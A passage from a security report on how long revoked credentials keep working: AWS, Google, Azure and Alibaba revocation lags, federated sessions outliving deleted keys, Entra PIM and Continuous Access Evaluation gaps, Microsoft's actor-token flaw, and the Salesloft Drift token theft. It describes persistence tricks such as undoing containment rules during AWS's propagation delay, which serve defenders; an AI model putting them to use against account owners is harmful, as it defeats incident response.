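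GitHub has changed the job token too, mainly for speed and reliability. The job token is a kind of installation token, and on 2 October 2026 GitHub finished moving installation tokens to a self-contained format by default. Their permissions, repository limits and standard one-hour expiry stayed the same. According to GitHub's summary of the year's changes, people who find a leaked installation token can now have it revoked through an automated service, which helps if the token is valid for another hour but is too slow if it expires within a second.

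Most of these measures limit what an attacker can leave behind or where an outsider's code can run, which seems more promising than trying to shorten the window for an attack from two seconds to one. But many are optional for existing organisations, and Houwing notes that some break workflows that people rely on. GitHub has been willing to accept some breakage. In November it announced that from 2 December 2026 it would block by default an often-abused trigger that lets an outsider's proposed change start a workflow with write permissions and access to secrets.

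The same month, GitHub released a feature for running coding agents inside these build jobs. By default, the agent's job can only read, and a separate job with its own narrow permissions makes any changes, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). If the token from the agent's job leaked, a thief who used it before it expired could not create a branch or move a tag. Developers lose that protection if they give the agent write permission directly, and it doesn't cover custom jobs they add.

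## How long deleted cloud credentials keep working

The CodeQL job token kept working for about a second after its job ended. Deleted credentials at the large cloud providers keep working longer, from about four seconds to nearly 23 minutes in published tests. The cause is a design called eventual consistency. A provider runs servers in many places, with separate copies of the records that show which credentials are valid and what they allow. When an owner deletes a credential, the change reaches these copies at different times, so a server that doesn't have the change yet may still accept the credential while others refuse it.

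AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page for the company's system of identities and permissions, gives two reasons why a change, such as deleting a credential, may not take effect immediately. Changes take time to travel between servers and regions. AWS also caches records to avoid looking them up for every request, and a change may have no effect until the cached copy expires.

### Four seconds on AWS

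Programs that use AWS often hold an access key, a credential with no expiry date. If a thief copies the key, the owner has to disable it or remove its permissions. Either change takes effect after about four seconds, according to Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*.

AWS displays a permission change at once but takes about four seconds to enforce it. An intruder who can only read one folder gets a few more files in that time, but the delay is far more serious when the stolen key can edit permissions. Suppose a responder attaches a rule to the stolen account that denies every action. Within a second or two, the intruder's program finds the rule in the account's settings and deletes it, which the account still has permission to do, so there is no rule left to enforce when the four seconds are up. The intruder keeps full access, and a responder who saw AWS accept the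 rule may think the account is safe.

Agavriloae reported this to AWS, which then stopped intruders from using a deleted key to create a replacement. When he wrote his article, intruders could still exploit the delay before other changes took effect, such as attaching rules, altering group membership and deleting roles.

His employer, OFFENSAI, has since released a tool that automates the intruder's actions so that security teams can practice responding. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes nearly a dozen attempts to shut the tool out of an account where it had administrator rights. Sonrai's tester had tried early versions and suggested improvements, so the tool was well prepared. The tester rewrote the tool's permissions, added rules that denied everything, applied AWS's ready-made quarantine rules and ran AWS's automated containment procedure. The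 tool reversed every change in time to keep its access. AWS's usual method of revoking a role's sessions also failed, because it too works by attaching a deny rule.

Deactivating the key didn't stop the tool either. AWS's fix prevented the tool from using the deactivated key to create a new one directly, but the key still worked for a few seconds, long enough for the tool to switch to a different identity. Fast scripts sometimes interrupted the switch, but Sonrai doesn't expect them to work reliably against other tools.

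A service control policy did work. AWS customers can group accounts into an organisation and use these policies to limit what anyone in a member account may do, and even a full administrator of that account can't remove them. Agavriloae therefore recommends that responders first use such a policy to deny the stolen identity all access, and only then delete keys and revoke sessions. He writes that the block takes effect immediately, but according to AWS's help page, changes in its other services also take time to spread. An intruder may get a few more requests through, but can't use them to lift the block.

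Accounts outside an organisation have no such policies, and the policies don't apply to the organisation's own management account.

An intruder needs a powerful credential to reverse containment in this way, and many leaked credentials are powerful enough. Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 64,024 AWS key pairs in public places between August 2022 and August 2026. About one in six belonged to a root user, the identity with full control of an AWS account. The company later retested 10,616 of the pairs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* that 88% of them still worked and that 768 keys gave full control of an account. AWS has a containment policy for leaked keys, but according to Constantin it still leaves an intruder many options.

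### Up to 23 minutes at Google

Programs send a Google API key with each request to services such as Maps or Gemini, Google's family of AI models. When an owner deletes a key, Google's website removes it from view and displays the message "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests."

Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes a 2026 test by the security company Aikido of how long deleted keys keep working. In each of ten trials over two days, the testers created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They chose that rate to reach as many of Google's servers as possible without straining them. The keys worked for a median of around 16 minutes after deletion, with a minimum of nearly 8 and a maximum of nearly 23. An attacker would have no reason to limit the request rate, and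 Leon can't rule out that a faster test would have found that keys work for longer.

Access declined unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Aikido then ran five more trials from rented machines in three Google regions at once. Across the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the eastern United States, 49% from western Europe and 22% from South-East Asia. The Asian machine lost access fastest, although the testers had expected deletions to take effect later for machines far from the US. Leon can't explain this from outside Google, and notes that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily connect to servers in Singapore.

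For a rough idea of what a thief could do, suppose they send four requests a second for the median lag of 16 minutes, from a region where 49% succeed:

4 × 60 × 16 × 0.49 ≈ 1,880 accepted requests

From South-East Asia the total would be about 845. The 16 minutes and the 49% come from different experiments, so these are only estimates.

The harm depends on what the thief wants. According to Leon, a thief can download uploaded files and cached conversations if the owner's project uses Gemini. 1,880 requests would probably be enough to download many of them. Running up a large bill takes longer. Truffle Security cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. That averages about $28 a minute, so another 23 minutes at the same rate would add roughly $650.

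The uneven results can also mislead an owner who checks whether a deletion has worked. If each request independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, ten test requests will all fail about 60% of the time even though the key still works. Google's traffic graph shows accepted requests under the key that made them, but it groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one label. A responder therefore can't tell a thief's failed attempts from those of a forgotten program using an old key. Leon advises owners to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation and watch for accepted requests during that time.

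Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. Bitdefender, another security company, reports that Aikido said Google considered a fix infeasible. On 22 May 2026 Google reopened the report at its highest priority, P0, but it doesn't appear to have announced a fix since.

Meanwhile, Google was moving Gemini to a newer type of key for a different reason. Thieves were copying older keys from public web pages and using Gemini at the owners' expense. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's documentation, Gemini would refuse older keys without usage restrictions from 19 June and all older keys from September. In the forum thread *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a reply on Google's behalf says that AI Studio, the company's site for Gemini developers, now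 creates only the newer type.

One of the newer keys stopped working about a minute after Aikido deleted it, so the switch should remove most of the delay for Gemini users. It doesn't help owners who use the older keys with Maps or with BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, where Aikido saw the same long lag.

### Sessions that survive the key

A thief who uses a stolen AWS access key before its owner deletes it may keep access afterwards. AWS lets the holder of a user's access key open a federated session, a set of temporary credentials intended for giving other people or programs limited access. These credentials are derived from the key, but deactivating the key doesn't end the session. Frichette points out in *Survive Access Key Deletion with sts:GetFederationToken* that deleting the key doesn't end it either. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *How Adversaries Can Persist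 with AWS User Federation* that it found intruders using these sessions in several investigations.

A session started with the key lasts 12 hours by default and can last up to 36, so a thief who starts one just before the owner deletes the key can keep access for another day and a half. Until the owner disables the key, the thief can also keep using it to start new sessions.

CrowdStrike finds that many responders deactivate the key but leave the user's account in place, partly because they are trained to preserve evidence. If the account has enough permissions, the intruder can undo the response. AWS restricts the permission changes that a federated session can make, but in a test, CrowdStrike used an exception to this restriction to reactivate a key about ten minutes after opening the session.

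The session never has more permissions than the user who created it, and AWS applies changes in that user's permissions to the session. Responders can therefore end the session with a rule that denies the user everything. CrowdStrike prefers this to deleting the user or removing existing permissions, because investigators can still see what the intruder was able to do and the owner can restore normal service more easily.

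However, an intruder with the right permissions could remove that rule during the four-second delay, as OFFENSAI's tool does. A service control policy avoids this problem, and CrowdStrike accepts either method. Only a service control policy works on a session opened with a root user's key. Such a session lasts at most an hour, but responders can't end it early if the account doesn't belong to an organisation.

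CrowdStrike also recommends banning federated sessions in advance with a service control policy. Few companies use these sessions, so a ban would probably disrupt little. Where they are rare, any sign of one is also a useful warning.

### How soon thieves use a leaked key

Researchers measure how quickly thieves use stolen keys by planting decoys, which look genuine but give little or no access and send an alert when someone tries them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports the fastest recent result, from decoy servers that issued AWS credentials to programs searching for them. On 29 August, one server gave seventeen sets to a machine in Tokyo, and ten seconds later the thief tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels tried a stolen credential on the same model, also ten seconds after it was issued.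 AWS refused these requests because the decoys' permissions denied everything.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a similar five-day observation in May 2026. In six cases, thieves first used an AWS key between about 30 and 105 seconds after reading it. A seventh key went unused for 37 minutes, possibly because it was waiting in a queue. One thief spent six minutes checking whether a key could reach file storage, email and text messaging.

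Often, one machine took a key and a different one tried it. Some of the machines that tried keys had never contacted the decoy server, so someone must have passed the keys on. One group of machines was still trying a key at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down. Taking down the file that exposed a key therefore doesn't remove the need to revoke the key.

Other studies report longer times, partly because they include the search for the key, whereas the 2026 decoy studies count from the moment a thief obtained it. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites an earlier Cybenari study in which someone found and used a key from GitHub within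 127 seconds.

How soon someone tries a leaked key also depends on where it leaks. In an older test, SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, saw attempts on decoy keys it left on GitHub within minutes, while keys left elsewhere went untested for days. Almost all the GitHub attempts came from one company, and the group acknowledges that whoever picks up a key may be a researcher or a security firm rather than a thief.

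To stop a thief who needs only ten seconds on AWS, the owner would have to notice the theft and disable the key within about six seconds, because the change takes about four seconds to spread. That is hardly possible with ordinary monitoring, since AWS typically delivers its audit logs 5 to 15 minutes after the event, according to CyberDesserts. The revocation lag on AWS therefore usually adds little to the exposure window, unless the intruder uses it to reverse the containment.

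By contrast, an older Google key kept working for nearly eight minutes after deletion in the shortest of Aikido's ten trials, so a thief would have that long even if the owner deleted the key at the moment of the theft. The decoys in these studies were AWS keys, so the comparison assumes that thieves act on Google keys about as quickly.

Many owners never revoke a leaked key. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that a search of 224 million public repositories found 543,699 credentials that still worked in July 2026, half of which had been public for more than 784 days. The 784-day figure overstates how long a typical leaked key survives, because the search counted only credentials that nobody had revoked. Even so, the owners of those keys have a far larger problem than a 23-minute lag. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found another 1,748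 valid keys exposed on websites, and notes that some cloud providers now disable leaked keys automatically or warn their owners.

### The case for accepting a delay

Providers have good reasons to accept some delay. If servers had to consult one central record for every permission check, requests would take longer, and if that record failed, servers would have to refuse everyone or accept credentials unchecked. Local copies keep customers' systems running through such faults, and for most changes a few seconds of inconsistency does no harm. AWS's help page advises customers to keep permission changes out of the parts of their software that must always work, and to verify that a change has spread before relying on it.

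These reasons justify a delay of a few seconds better than one of 23 minutes. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* adds rough timings for Alibaba Cloud and Microsoft Azure. One researcher measured them in February 2026, using programs that checked about once a second. The rows in the table below were measured in different ways, so only large differences between them mean much.

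| What the owner withdrew | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| AWS permissions | about 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Google service-account key | about 5 seconds | Leon |
| Alibaba Cloud permissions | about 7 seconds | *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* |
| Azure user account | about 14 seconds | *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* |
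| Newer Gemini API key | about 1 minute | Leon |
| Older Google API key | about 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |

In most of Leon's measurements, Google has both the fastest credential to stop working after deletion, the service-account key, and the slowest, the API key. A service-account key, which a program uses to log in under its own Google identity, stops working in about five seconds. Google runs that system at enormous scale too, so it is hard to accept that it couldn't disable deleted API keys faster. Perhaps long caching saves a lot of work for keys that millions of web pages send, but then Google would be choosing the delay to save that work.

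Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes a standard that every leaked credential be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". If a credential keeps working for four or five seconds after deletion, most of that minute is left for deciding and acting. The delay for a newer Gemini key would take up nearly all of the minute, and the delay for an older Google key would be many times longer than the minute.

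A delay in sending a deletion to a server also does more harm than a delay in sending a new permission, because it lets a thief keep access rather than making a legitimate user wait and try again. A provider could send deletions ahead of other changes, or at least show the owner that a deletion is still in progress. Owners of the older Google keys had no way to speed up a deletion or confirm that it was complete.

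The lag also limits just-in-time access. If a program creates an older type of Google API key for a five-minute task and deletes it afterwards, the key may work for up to 28 minutes. A self-contained token that expires after five minutes doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to revoke it.

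## Timed administrator roles and irrevocable service tokens in Microsoft Entra

Just-in-time access matters most for administrators, because they can change everyone else's accounts. Microsoft offers it in Entra ID, the identity service that handles logins for Microsoft 365, Azure and many applications from other companies. Each customer has a separate directory in Entra, called a tenant. The most powerful role in a tenant is Global Administrator, whose holder can create accounts, change security rules and take control of the customer's Azure resources.

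Entra's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) lets administrators take on a powerful role for an hour or an afternoon at a time. Some companies aim for zero standing privilege, where nobody holds such a role between tasks. But Microsoft's own services used tokens that customers could not see or restrict and that nobody could revoke.

### From eligibility to deactivation

An administrator first makes a user eligible for a role, either permanently or between two dates. The user has to activate the role before using it. According to Microsoft, activation gives them the same access as a permanent holder.

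To activate a role, the user selects it in PIM, enters a reason and chooses a duration, up to a maximum the company sets between one and 24 hours. The user can also limit the role to certain resources or request a later start. PIM may require a support ticket number, although Microsoft notes that PIM doesn't check the number against any ticketing system. It may also require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a phone prompt. Users who gave that proof earlier in the session may not have to repeat it.

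For some roles, a colleague has to approve the request. PIM emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to respond, and the first response decides the request. Microsoft doesn't let people approve their own requests, and it doesn't let programs approve requests at all.

PIM then assigns the role within seconds. It removes the role just as quickly when the time runs out or the user deactivates it. Users can't deactivate a role in the first five minutes.

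Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a case in which the removal can fail. PIM can also make someone the temporary owner of a user group, but Entra doesn't allow the removal of a group's last owner. If the permanent owner has left in the meantime, PIM keeps trying for 30 days to end the temporary ownership and then stops, so the temporary owner remains an owner indefinitely.

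### Tokens issued before the role ends

When PIM removes a role, it changes a record in Entra, but the user may still hold a token from before the change. Microsoft says Entra decides what that token allows by either reading the user's roles from a list inside the token or looking up their current roles, "depending on the circumstance", but doesn't specify the circumstances. Other services may use either method or one of their own, according to Microsoft's *Access token claims reference*.

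If a service looks up the holder's current roles, access should end within seconds of the role expiring. If it instead reads the list of roles inside the token, access can continue until the token expires, by default after about an hour. For example, if an administrator activates a role from 14:00 to 15:00 and obtains a one-hour token at 14:55, a service that reads the list would treat the holder as an administrator until 15:55.

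Applications can add their own delays. Microsoft warns that an application that has cached a user's role may continue to grant access after the role ends. According to Microsoft's advice on removing a user's access, many websites also issue their own session token after a login, and Entra can't directly revoke it. Microsoft acknowledged in an earlier notice that administrators who had lost their rights could keep using the Microsoft 365 admin center for up to an hour.

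Singh (2019) asked on Microsoft's community forum whether someone who activates a role for 30 minutes really has it for at least an hour. Someone replied that the access lasts only while the role is active.

An experiment gives that reply some support, at least for Microsoft Graph, the main interface through which programs use Entra and Microsoft 365. usd HeroLab's *Entra ID*, a security advisory from March 2026, describes a token obtained before the user activated a role. After the activation, the old token could be used to do what the role allowed, such as creating an account. The token couldn't have listed a role that the user didn't yet have, so the service must have looked up the user's roles. The same lookup would presumably remove the role's permissions when the role ends, but the advisory covers only the activation.

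### What Continuous Access Evaluation changes

Entra's access tokens are self-contained, so disabling an account doesn't by itself stop the user's existing tokens from working. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made applications less reliable "without eliminating risks". In January 2022, it made Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) generally available. With CAE, Entra notifies participating services when something important happens to an account, and they then refuse that user's existing tokens. This is a version of the back-channel that the 2013 revocation standard mentioned but didn't define.

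Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notice:

- someone deletes or disables the account
- the password changes
- an administrator turns on MFA for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Entra's threat detection rates the user as high-risk

The end of a PIM role isn't on the list. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, leaves open whether services detect a role's removal before the token expires. An administrator who wants to be sure can revoke the user's refresh tokens, an event that is on the list. Microsoft suggests the same for changes in group membership, which can otherwise take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, its email system.

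Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW timed four services, measuring each event three times and checking every ten seconds. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the old token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset, and Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes. All four immediately refused requests from a forbidden network, because they hold a copy of the network rules and don't have to wait for a notice from Entra.

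Most of Microsoft's services don't support CAE. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of them and found signs of CAE in only 33. It found none in Azure's management interface, storage service or vault for secret keys. Microsoft has continued to add services, and Wong (2025) announced support in Azure DevOps, a set of tools for software teams. Even where a service supports CAE, the client chooses whether to request a token that uses it. ERNW points out that an attacker with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, which CAE notices don't affect.

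CAE also extends the lifetime of some tokens to as much as 28 hours. Microsoft reasons that the lifetime matters less now that events can end access, but this is true only of the events on the list. In the earlier example, a 28-hour token obtained at 14:55 would expire at 18:55 the next day. If the service read the administrator's role from the token, a one-hour role could give almost 29 hours of access. ERNW didn't test that combination, and only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens. ERNW also found that companies can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

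### The case for just-in-time access

The argument for Privileged Identity Management (PIM) starts from the fact that administrators rarely use their powers. With PIM, a role that someone needs for four hours a week would be active about 2.4% of the time, so an attacker who breaks in at a random moment will probably find it inactive.

But a thief who has stolen an administrator's token can wait for the administrator to activate a role. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) points out that a stolen refresh token can last up to 90 days and that the thief can keep renewing it, while PIM checks users only when they activate a role. In its example, the thief has tokens from an administrator's Teams session, which didn't require MFA. After the administrator passes the MFA check and activates a role, the thief renews the stolen token and can use the role without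 passing any check.

The usd HeroLab test exploited the same weakness without even renewing the token. Microsoft told the company that the behavior was "working as designed".

The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to get into those accounts and registered 48 devices of their own in Entra. These registrations last, so responders have to find and remove them separately.

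A thief who takes over an eligible account can activate its role, which weakens supporters' other argument that just-in-time access should leave nothing worth stealing in an idle account. In another Compass Security test, the stolen token recorded that the user had already passed MFA, and the role required no approval. The tester activated the role for five hours, giving a two-word reason, and switched off the rule that required MFA throughout the company. The rule would have stayed off after the role expired.

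Companies can make it harder to activate a role with a stolen token by requiring a new login for each activation. Compass Security found that a thief could still activate a role with tokens less than five minutes old. For ten minutes after a new login, Microsoft also lets the user activate other roles without logging in again.

Microsoft warns that after someone activates a role on an approved device, they can use it from an unapproved one. One of its remedies is a second login rule for anyone whose role is active. The usd HeroLab test bypassed a rule of this kind because the token was issued before the activation, when the rule didn't yet apply. The company recommends applying such rules to groups of users instead, so that they always cover eligible administrators.

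Requiring someone else to approve each request can also stop a thief who tries to activate a role. Compass Security recommends approval for the most powerful roles but advises against it for roles that people use every day, because approvers tire of constant requests. Even a careful approver may see little more than a name, a role and a written reason, all of which a thief in the administrator's account can supply. Approval also doesn't stop a thief who waits for the real administrator to activate the role, because that request is genuine.

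The approver can't know what the user will do with the role. PIM's logs record who activated it but not what they did next, according to Token Security's *Common Gaps in Azure Privileged Identity Management Deployments* (2024). Investigators have to look for the user's later actions in other logs.

A time limit doesn't reduce what a role can do while it is active. A Global Administrator needs only a few minutes to create a second administrator account with no time limit. Compass Security recommends a limit of two to four hours for the most powerful roles but often finds a maximum of more than four, which users tend to leave unchanged. Permiso's *Privileged Identity Management (PIM)* criticises many organisations for keeping the default settings for most roles and changing only the eight-hour activation time.

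Zero standing privilege has exceptions too. Token Security notes that programs often hold permanent roles that nobody has to activate, and an AI agent that logs in as a program could also hold one. Companies also need emergency accounts. Microsoft warns that a company can lock itself out if all its top administrators are only eligible for their roles, activation requires approval and nobody has chosen an approver. Compass Security would allow permanent roles only for emergency accounts.

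No one seems to have published measurements of whether PIM reduces break-ins. Microsoft's overview gives reasons to expect a benefit but no incident figures, and security companies' tests show what an attacker can do but don't measure how often PIM stops one. A fair comparison would be difficult because companies that configure PIM strictly probably take other precautions too. Still, PIM forces an attacker either to wait or to make a request that leaves a record. This helps most when activation requires a new login and sends an alert that someone will read.

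### Actor tokens

PIM and login rules govern people and programs that get their access through a customer's tenant, but some of Microsoft's services could reach customer data another way. Kannan (2025), a deputy security chief at Microsoft, explained in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* that one service could read content held by another without proving that any user was involved, and could therefore act as any user. Kannan wrote on 8 July that more than 200 engineers had helped remove over 1,000 such arrangements.

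Six days later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw in one that remained. His *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the "actor tokens" that services such as Exchange used when they acted for a user, for example to create a group. Microsoft signed the actor token, but the service then put it inside an unsigned token that named the user, and the receiving service accepted that name.

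Anyone who had an actor token could therefore make an unsigned token naming any user. An actor token worked with one receiving service for 24 hours and couldn't be revoked in that time. Microsoft didn't log the actor tokens it issued, and Entra had no record of the unsigned tokens because services made them without contacting it. Customers' login rules, known in Entra as Conditional Access, didn't apply.

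An actor token should have worked only in the tenant it came from. But Azure AD Graph, the older interface that Microsoft Graph replaced, didn't check this properly. Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant also worked in others. An attacker could have read a company's user details, security rules and stored keys for encrypted disks. By impersonating a Global Administrator, they could have changed anything in the tenant and gained access to its email, files and Azure resources.

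Mollema believes that the flaw exposed every tenant except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds. Companies often invite one another's employees as guests, and an attacker could have used the guest records to move from one tenant to the next. He estimates that an attacker with a single actor token could have collected the information needed to break into most tenants within minutes. He tried the individual steps only in his own tenants, where the access worked. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official vulnerability record, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

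According to Mollema, no setting could have protected an individual company. PIM might have left an attacker with fewer active administrators to impersonate. However, Microsoft says PIM prevents the removal of the last active Global Administrator, so an attacker would normally have found at least one.

Microsoft had announced that Azure AD Graph would stop working on 1 July 2025, two weeks before Mollema's report. Microsoft later planned only one or two temporary test outages between late July and early September. The flaw would have been useless if the company had kept to the first date.

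Microsoft released a fix worldwide on 17 July, three days after the report. On 6 August, it also stopped customers' tenants from obtaining actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, reserving them for its internal services. The July fix corrected the tenant check in Azure AD Graph, so the service could block tokens from the wrong tenant even if they had hours left before expiring. A thief could still have used a leaked actor token in the tenant it came from, because that token would pass the check. Actor tokens can't be revoked, so Microsoft would have had to wait for the token to expire or shut off the service receiving it.

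Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's security response center, told The Stack (2025) that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Customers can't confirm this themselves because Azure AD Graph gave them no record of what anyone read. A limited preview of such logs existed, but Mollema knew of no tenant with access to it. Changes did usually leave a record, with the administrator's address beside the name of a service such as Exchange, an odd combination that investigators can search for.

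Gallagher added that Microsoft had sped up the old protocol's retirement. Mollema complains that the company doesn't disclose how many services still use actor tokens. Microsoft (2023) set a retirement date of 2 April 2026 for customers' use of the issuing service with SharePoint, but that notice doesn't cover its internal services. Microsoft is also moving its applications to a standard library for checking tokens, which should make a missing check less likely.

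Actor tokens expired after 24 hours, which is little protection against an attack that takes minutes. A company that limited administrator roles to one hour would have reduced what a thief could do with a stolen administrator account. But it would have been almost as exposed to someone with an actor token as a company with permanent administrator roles.

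## The Salesloft Drift token theft, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes likely buyers to sales staff. To do this, it needs access to the companies' own systems, above all Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. In August 2025, an intruder stole the tokens that gave Drift this access and used them to copy those records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

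### One company with everyone's tokens

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. A customer's administrator connects Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, much as the woman in the earlier example lets a printing service fetch her photos. Drift stores the resulting tokens so it can keep working after the administrator logs out. Customers could also connect Drift to many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025).

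Salesloft therefore held working credentials for accounts at hundreds of other companies, and an intruder who stole those credentials didn't have to break into any of the companies. The victims also had little chance of noticing. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which reviews this theft and several like it, explains that the intruders' requests often looked like an integration's normal traffic and set off none of the usual login warnings.

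### Why short lifetimes didn't limit the theft

An application that holds a Salesforce refresh token can replace each expired access token, as Salesforce's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Flow* describes, without anyone logging in or approving anything.

The refresh token may have no expiry date. By default, it works until the user or an administrator revokes it, according to *Understanding Refresh Tokens in Salesforce*, a guide from the online form company Jotform. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends limiting refresh tokens to 90 days or fewer and access tokens to 15 minutes.

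Suppose Drift's access tokens did last 15 minutes. The first known data theft was on 8 August, and Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August. In those 12 days, a thief with one refresh token could have obtained 12 × 24 × 4 = 1,152 access tokens in a row. If L is the lifetime of an access token, and revoking the refresh token doesn't cancel access tokens already issued, the exposure window for the whole series is:

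W = (revocation of the refresh token + L) − time of theft

That comes to 12 days and 15 minutes. Reducing L from an hour to 15 minutes would have saved 45 minutes.

Google's account mentions refresh tokens only among the tokens that Salesloft revoked. Foulger (2026), of the security company Darktrace, writes in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* that the attackers used refresh tokens to stay in Salesforce without logging in again. This is consistent with the dates at Cloudflare, one of the victims, where the intruder used a stolen Drift credential over four and a half days.

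### From GitHub to the customers' records

Most of the dates come from two first-hand accounts, Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the notices Salesloft posted in its *Trust Center*. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated for Salesloft.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
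| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows |
| Not published | The intruder enters Drift's AWS environment and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem and, with Salesforce, revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
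| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in or connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

CyberScoop pointed out that, as of early September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. In its closing summary, Mandiant said the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, but it did not say how the intruder obtained them.

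Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security, didn't indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. In the same notice, Salesloft told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they were unaffected, which turned out to be wrong. The intruder had used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mailboxes. Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce records untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email.

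The request to reconnect was risky because reconnecting gave Drift new tokens to store. Mandiant's timeline of suspicious activity runs until 5 September. If the intruder could still read Drift's stored tokens in late August, they could have taken the new ones too. Google's report lists no theft from Salesforce after 18 August, so this may never have happened.

### Searching the records for more credentials

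Companies also use Salesforce to handle support requests, and customers sometimes paste passwords, keys or logs into them. Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After copying the records, the intruder searched them for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Revoking Drift's tokens does not disable keys found this way.

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, published a log of the intruder's visits timed to the second. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of records it held. Over the next two days they copied some records, counted others and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. They returned on 16 August to count the support cases. The next day at 11:11:56 they started an export, and 3 minutes and 22 seconds later they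 had the text of the cases but no attachments. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

A single 15-minute token would have been enough for that export. The preparation took much longer, so without a refresh token the intruder would have had to get a new access token for each visit or work faster. They could work faster. Foulger describes a login, an apparent export and a deletion that all happened within a minute on 18 August, at a company that used Darktrace's monitoring.

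Nobody has established who the intruder was. Google calls the intruder UNC6395, and Cloudflare uses the name GRUB1. Members of a Telegram channel named after several well-known criminal groups, including ShinyHunters, claimed the theft without offering proof. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence tied the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group, and that the channel's members seemed to know only what the press had reported. In July 2026, Microsoft placed the Drift theft among campaigns whose methods resemble those of ShinyHunters. The resemblance is weak evidence of identity, because Google and several victims had already described the methods publicly.

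### Three delays

Cloudflare's log makes it possible to separate the time before anyone noticed the theft from the time it took to respond.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft to detection | Intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account, 12 August | Salesloft detects a problem, 20 August | 8 days |
| Detection to revocation | 20 August | Salesloft revokes the Salesforce tokens, 20 August | Less than a day |
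| Revocation to replacement | 20 August | Cloudflare replaces 104 API tokens found in the stolen text, 26 to 29 August | 6 to 9 days |

Most of the damage happened because detection was slow. The intruder had had Cloudflare's support cases for three days by the time Salesloft noticed anything. Detection took 151 days from the start of Mandiant's timeline. Darktrace's software flagged the one-minute visit on 18 August and suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm.

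Revocation was quick for Salesforce and slower elsewhere. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after confirming their theft on 28 August, 19 days after the intruder first used them. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft couldn't revoke those keys and had to ask the customers to revoke them.

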